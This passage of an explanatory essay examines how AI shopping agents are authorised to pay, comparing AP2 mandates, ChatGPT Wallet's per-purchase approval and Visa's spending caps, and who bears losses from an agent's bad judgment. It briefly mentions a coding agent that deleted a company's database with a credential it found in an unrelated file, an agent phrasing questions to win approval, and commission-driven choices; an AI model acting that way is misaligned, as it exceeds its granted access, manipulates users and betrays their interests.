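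The signature may not be the user's own, either. AP2 lets the user sign with a credential from an outside issuer, but it also lets the agent's provider obtain the user's consent on its own screen and sign with its own key, as in the shoe example. If the partner later says she never agreed to $210, the main evidence that she did would be the signature of the company whose agent spent the money.

Cancelling a mandate raises a similar problem. AP2 recommends that the agent offer a way to manage active mandates, but leaves managing them through an independent approval screen for later. *Artificial Id* argued that a principal must be able to revoke authority independently of the agent. Until AP2 supports this, a user who no longer trusts an agent may have to block the card.

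### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI avoids most of these problems for now by keeping the user present. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the product the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. The wallet works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, and is open to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

After saving a card, the user sees each order's contents, cost and payment card, and approves the order with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token only after this approval, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval creates a record of what the user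 allowed the agent to buy.

The order of these steps matters because a dot has no payment token to misuse until somebody has approved a particular purchase. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, by contrast, found a working credential in an unrelated file. The dot's user is in the same position as an AP2 user who approves a closed mandate for each purchase.

OpenAI plans to loosen this. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate purchases entirely "over time", within limits such as spending caps, purchase categories or time periods. A category is much looser than AP2's list of items, since an agent allowed to spend $210 on "shoes" could buy any pair within that budget, in any size.

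It is too early to judge the wallet by results. OpenAI says it started small to learn from real use, and neither Steele nor Pogorelec reports figures for purchases, refused approvals, disputes or losses. AP2's sample code uses simulated payment companies, so it provides no real results either. OpenAI's previous attempt, Instant Checkout, which it retired in March, is a reason for caution. According to Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, it was prone to errors, and because of OpenAI's fee, few merchants adopted it.

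### Visa's caps and the shops' blocks

Visa (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI on 10 June, five months before the wallet. Visa says the consumer or business sets guardrails, including spending limits and thresholds above which the agent needs approval. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* adds that users could restrict the agent to certain merchants, and that Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of card payments after a dispute). The same day, Visa (2026) announced a registry of agents and a system for scoring them.

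These controls would allow a graded mandate. The couple could let the agent spend up to $30 by itself at three shops, with a monthly cap, and require approval for everything else. But according to Axios, Visa and OpenAI did not yet know in June what the feature would look like for users. At launch, the wallet required approval for every purchase.

Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects customer approval of purchases to be common only at first. Ortutay and Sweet report that he asked his audience to imagine a customer who has approved purchases a thousand times and whose agent then asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

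A customer who agrees to give an agent more authority may have poor evidence for that decision, even after approving a thousand purchases. If she would have noticed every bad purchase and saw none, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are wrong. If she would have noticed only one bad purchase in ten, she can be equally confident only that fewer than 30 in 1,000 are wrong. Both figures assume that future purchases will resemble past ones, so they don't cover a new kind of fraud. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, which suggests that many shoppers would be closer to the second case.

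Better evidence would include how many items the couple returned and how often they corrected an order before approving it. They could also agree to something narrower than "don't check", such as letting the agent reorder household supplies for up to $30 from shops it has used before, for the next three months. The wallet provider should make this offer outside the conversation with the agent, because the agent could otherwise phrase the question to get a yes.

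Shops can also refuse agents altogether. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced restrictions in the week the wallet launched. Other shops block agents by accident, because their fraud systems look for automated checkouts and may decline a purchase that the customer wanted. Pogorelec explains that OpenAI asks businesses in its guide to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. This method identifies the agent but doesn't show whether the customer authorised the purchase.

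Blocking an agent can also send it to another seller. If one of the partner's two shops blocks an agent that has only a spending cap, the agent might buy from a reseller with no returns policy instead. The list of allowed merchants in her mandate would prevent that.

### Authorised, delivered and still wrong

Every control described so far checks whether the agent had permission. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, objects that permission is only half of the problem. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags without notice. Every payment is authorised, and every company delivers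 what the agent ordered.

Wagman argues that a signature can prove what the family authorised, but not that the agent understood their preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. AP2's documentation partly concedes this. Its FAQ presents signed proof of intent as the answer to mistaken purchases by agents, but its security section claims only that the constraints limit the damage (to $5,000 in the family's case) even if the model chooses badly.

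Wagman's first remedy is a mandate that records the user's intent: their priorities, the trade-offs they would accept, and when the agent must ask them first (for example, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me"). Some of these conditions would be much easier to check than others.

| What the family want | Could a shop or payment company check it? |
|---|---|
| No more than $5,000 in total | Yes, with AP2's budget constraint |
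| Travel on the right weekend | With a new constraint, because the existing date rule covers only the payment |
| No non-refundable flights without asking | With a new constraint, if the airline's signed cart states the fare rules |
| Two checked bags | With a new constraint, if the cart lists them |
| A hotel within ten minutes of the beach | Perhaps, if both sides accept the same map |
| A holiday the children will enjoy | No |

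One of AP2's own examples presents the same difficulty. A user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The amount range can enforce the price limit, but none of the ten constraints can express "close to the main stage".

Developers can add constraints to AP2 if they specify exactly how to evaluate them. A shop that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, so a rule about refunds would protect the family from the first day. But until airlines adopted the rule, the agent would have to go back to the family for every flight, refundable or not. After several interruptions, the family might delete the rule, much as people choose "full access" when a narrow credential is inconvenient.

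### Who should pay for bad judgment

No rule yet settles who pays when an agent stays within its spending authority but ignores what the user wanted. Wagman lists five candidates: the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company. Visa's Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that disputes will still turn on whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged that both could be true and "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing its tokens and data collection to prevent such cases, but he didn't say who would pay for those that still occur.

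Wagman suggests settling this in advance, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the holiday, that might give three different answers:

- If the family named the right weekend and the agent booked another, its provider could have prevented the mistake by comparing the two dates.
- If they wrote only "a hotel near the beach", they could have been more specific, but the agent could also have asked them what "near" meant.
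- If the airline's agent removed the bags without clearly saying so, the airline could have prevented the loss by disclosing the change.

AP2's mandates and receipts would help distinguish these cases, because they show which conditions the family signed and which cart the airline offered. They don't show what the family typed before the agent drafted the mandate. An arbiter would also need that conversation, which is on the provider's servers.

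Wagman's precedent is the card industry's change to chip cards, when the party that had not adopted the technology became liable for certain counterfeit fraud. That gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. The comparison is imperfect, because it is easy to establish whether a shop had a chip reader and much harder to establish whether a hotel was a reasonable choice. Contactless cards support the idea that liability encourages caution. Most UK banks, which pay for most of the fraud, kept their £100 limit after the regulator let them raise it. An agent provider that had to refund bad purchases would probably be slower to suggest that its customers stop checking.

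If providers paid for every purchase that disappointed a user, users would have little reason to write clear instructions, and some would claim refunds for holidays they just didn't enjoy. For ambiguous requests, it might work better if the user and the provider each bore a fixed share of the loss. Wagman doubts that the industry will adopt such a rule on its own, because every company helping to write the standards would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

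The third remedy is a duty of loyalty. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases for now, according to Constantin, but Instant Checkout charged merchants 4 percent. That fee would be $200 on the $5,000 holiday, and the agent's provider would earn more if the agent chose a more expensive hotel. Wagman calls for enforceable standards on whose interests an agent serves, how it discloses paid influence, and how outsiders can verify that it followed the user's mandate. Senator Warner's draft bill contains similar duties. A single booking would rarely reveal a breach, because there is usually a defensible reason to choose one hotel over another. An auditor would have to give the agent the same request many times, with and without a commission, and compare the results.

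### The case for approving each purchase

Most of the work in planning a holiday is comparing flights, hotels and dates, which could take the couple several evenings, while approving four bookings takes a few minutes. An agent can do the comparing even if it needs approval for each purchase. Wagman thinks such approval will not last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button, but this underrates the agent's work before the checkout.

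Approval at the end also has an advantage over conditions signed at the beginning, because the user sees the actual purchase. Few people would think to write "keep the checked bags" into a mandate, but many would notice a fare marked "no checked bags". The couple could have caught all three holiday mistakes this way if the screen had shown the dates, fare rules and hotel's location as clearly as the price. Purchases are also less frequent than a coding agent's commands, and people are more likely to read four requests a month than forty a day.

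Approval at the time of purchase fails when the user can't respond quickly enough. Concert tickets may sell out within minutes, and the price of a flight may drop at three in the morning. An open mandate, which the user approves in advance, suits these purchases because the user can usually name the item, the maximum price and the seller. It works badly for a whole holiday, which involves many choices the user hasn't specified. A wallet could therefore allow advance approval for a named product but require the user's confirmation before buying anything non-refundable that they described only in general terms.

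Approving each purchase also weakens the user's position in a dispute. If one of the partners uses Face ID to approve flights for the wrong weekend, the record will show that a person looked at the booking and accepted it. The provider can then blame the customer for its agent's mistake, even if the dates were in small print below the total.
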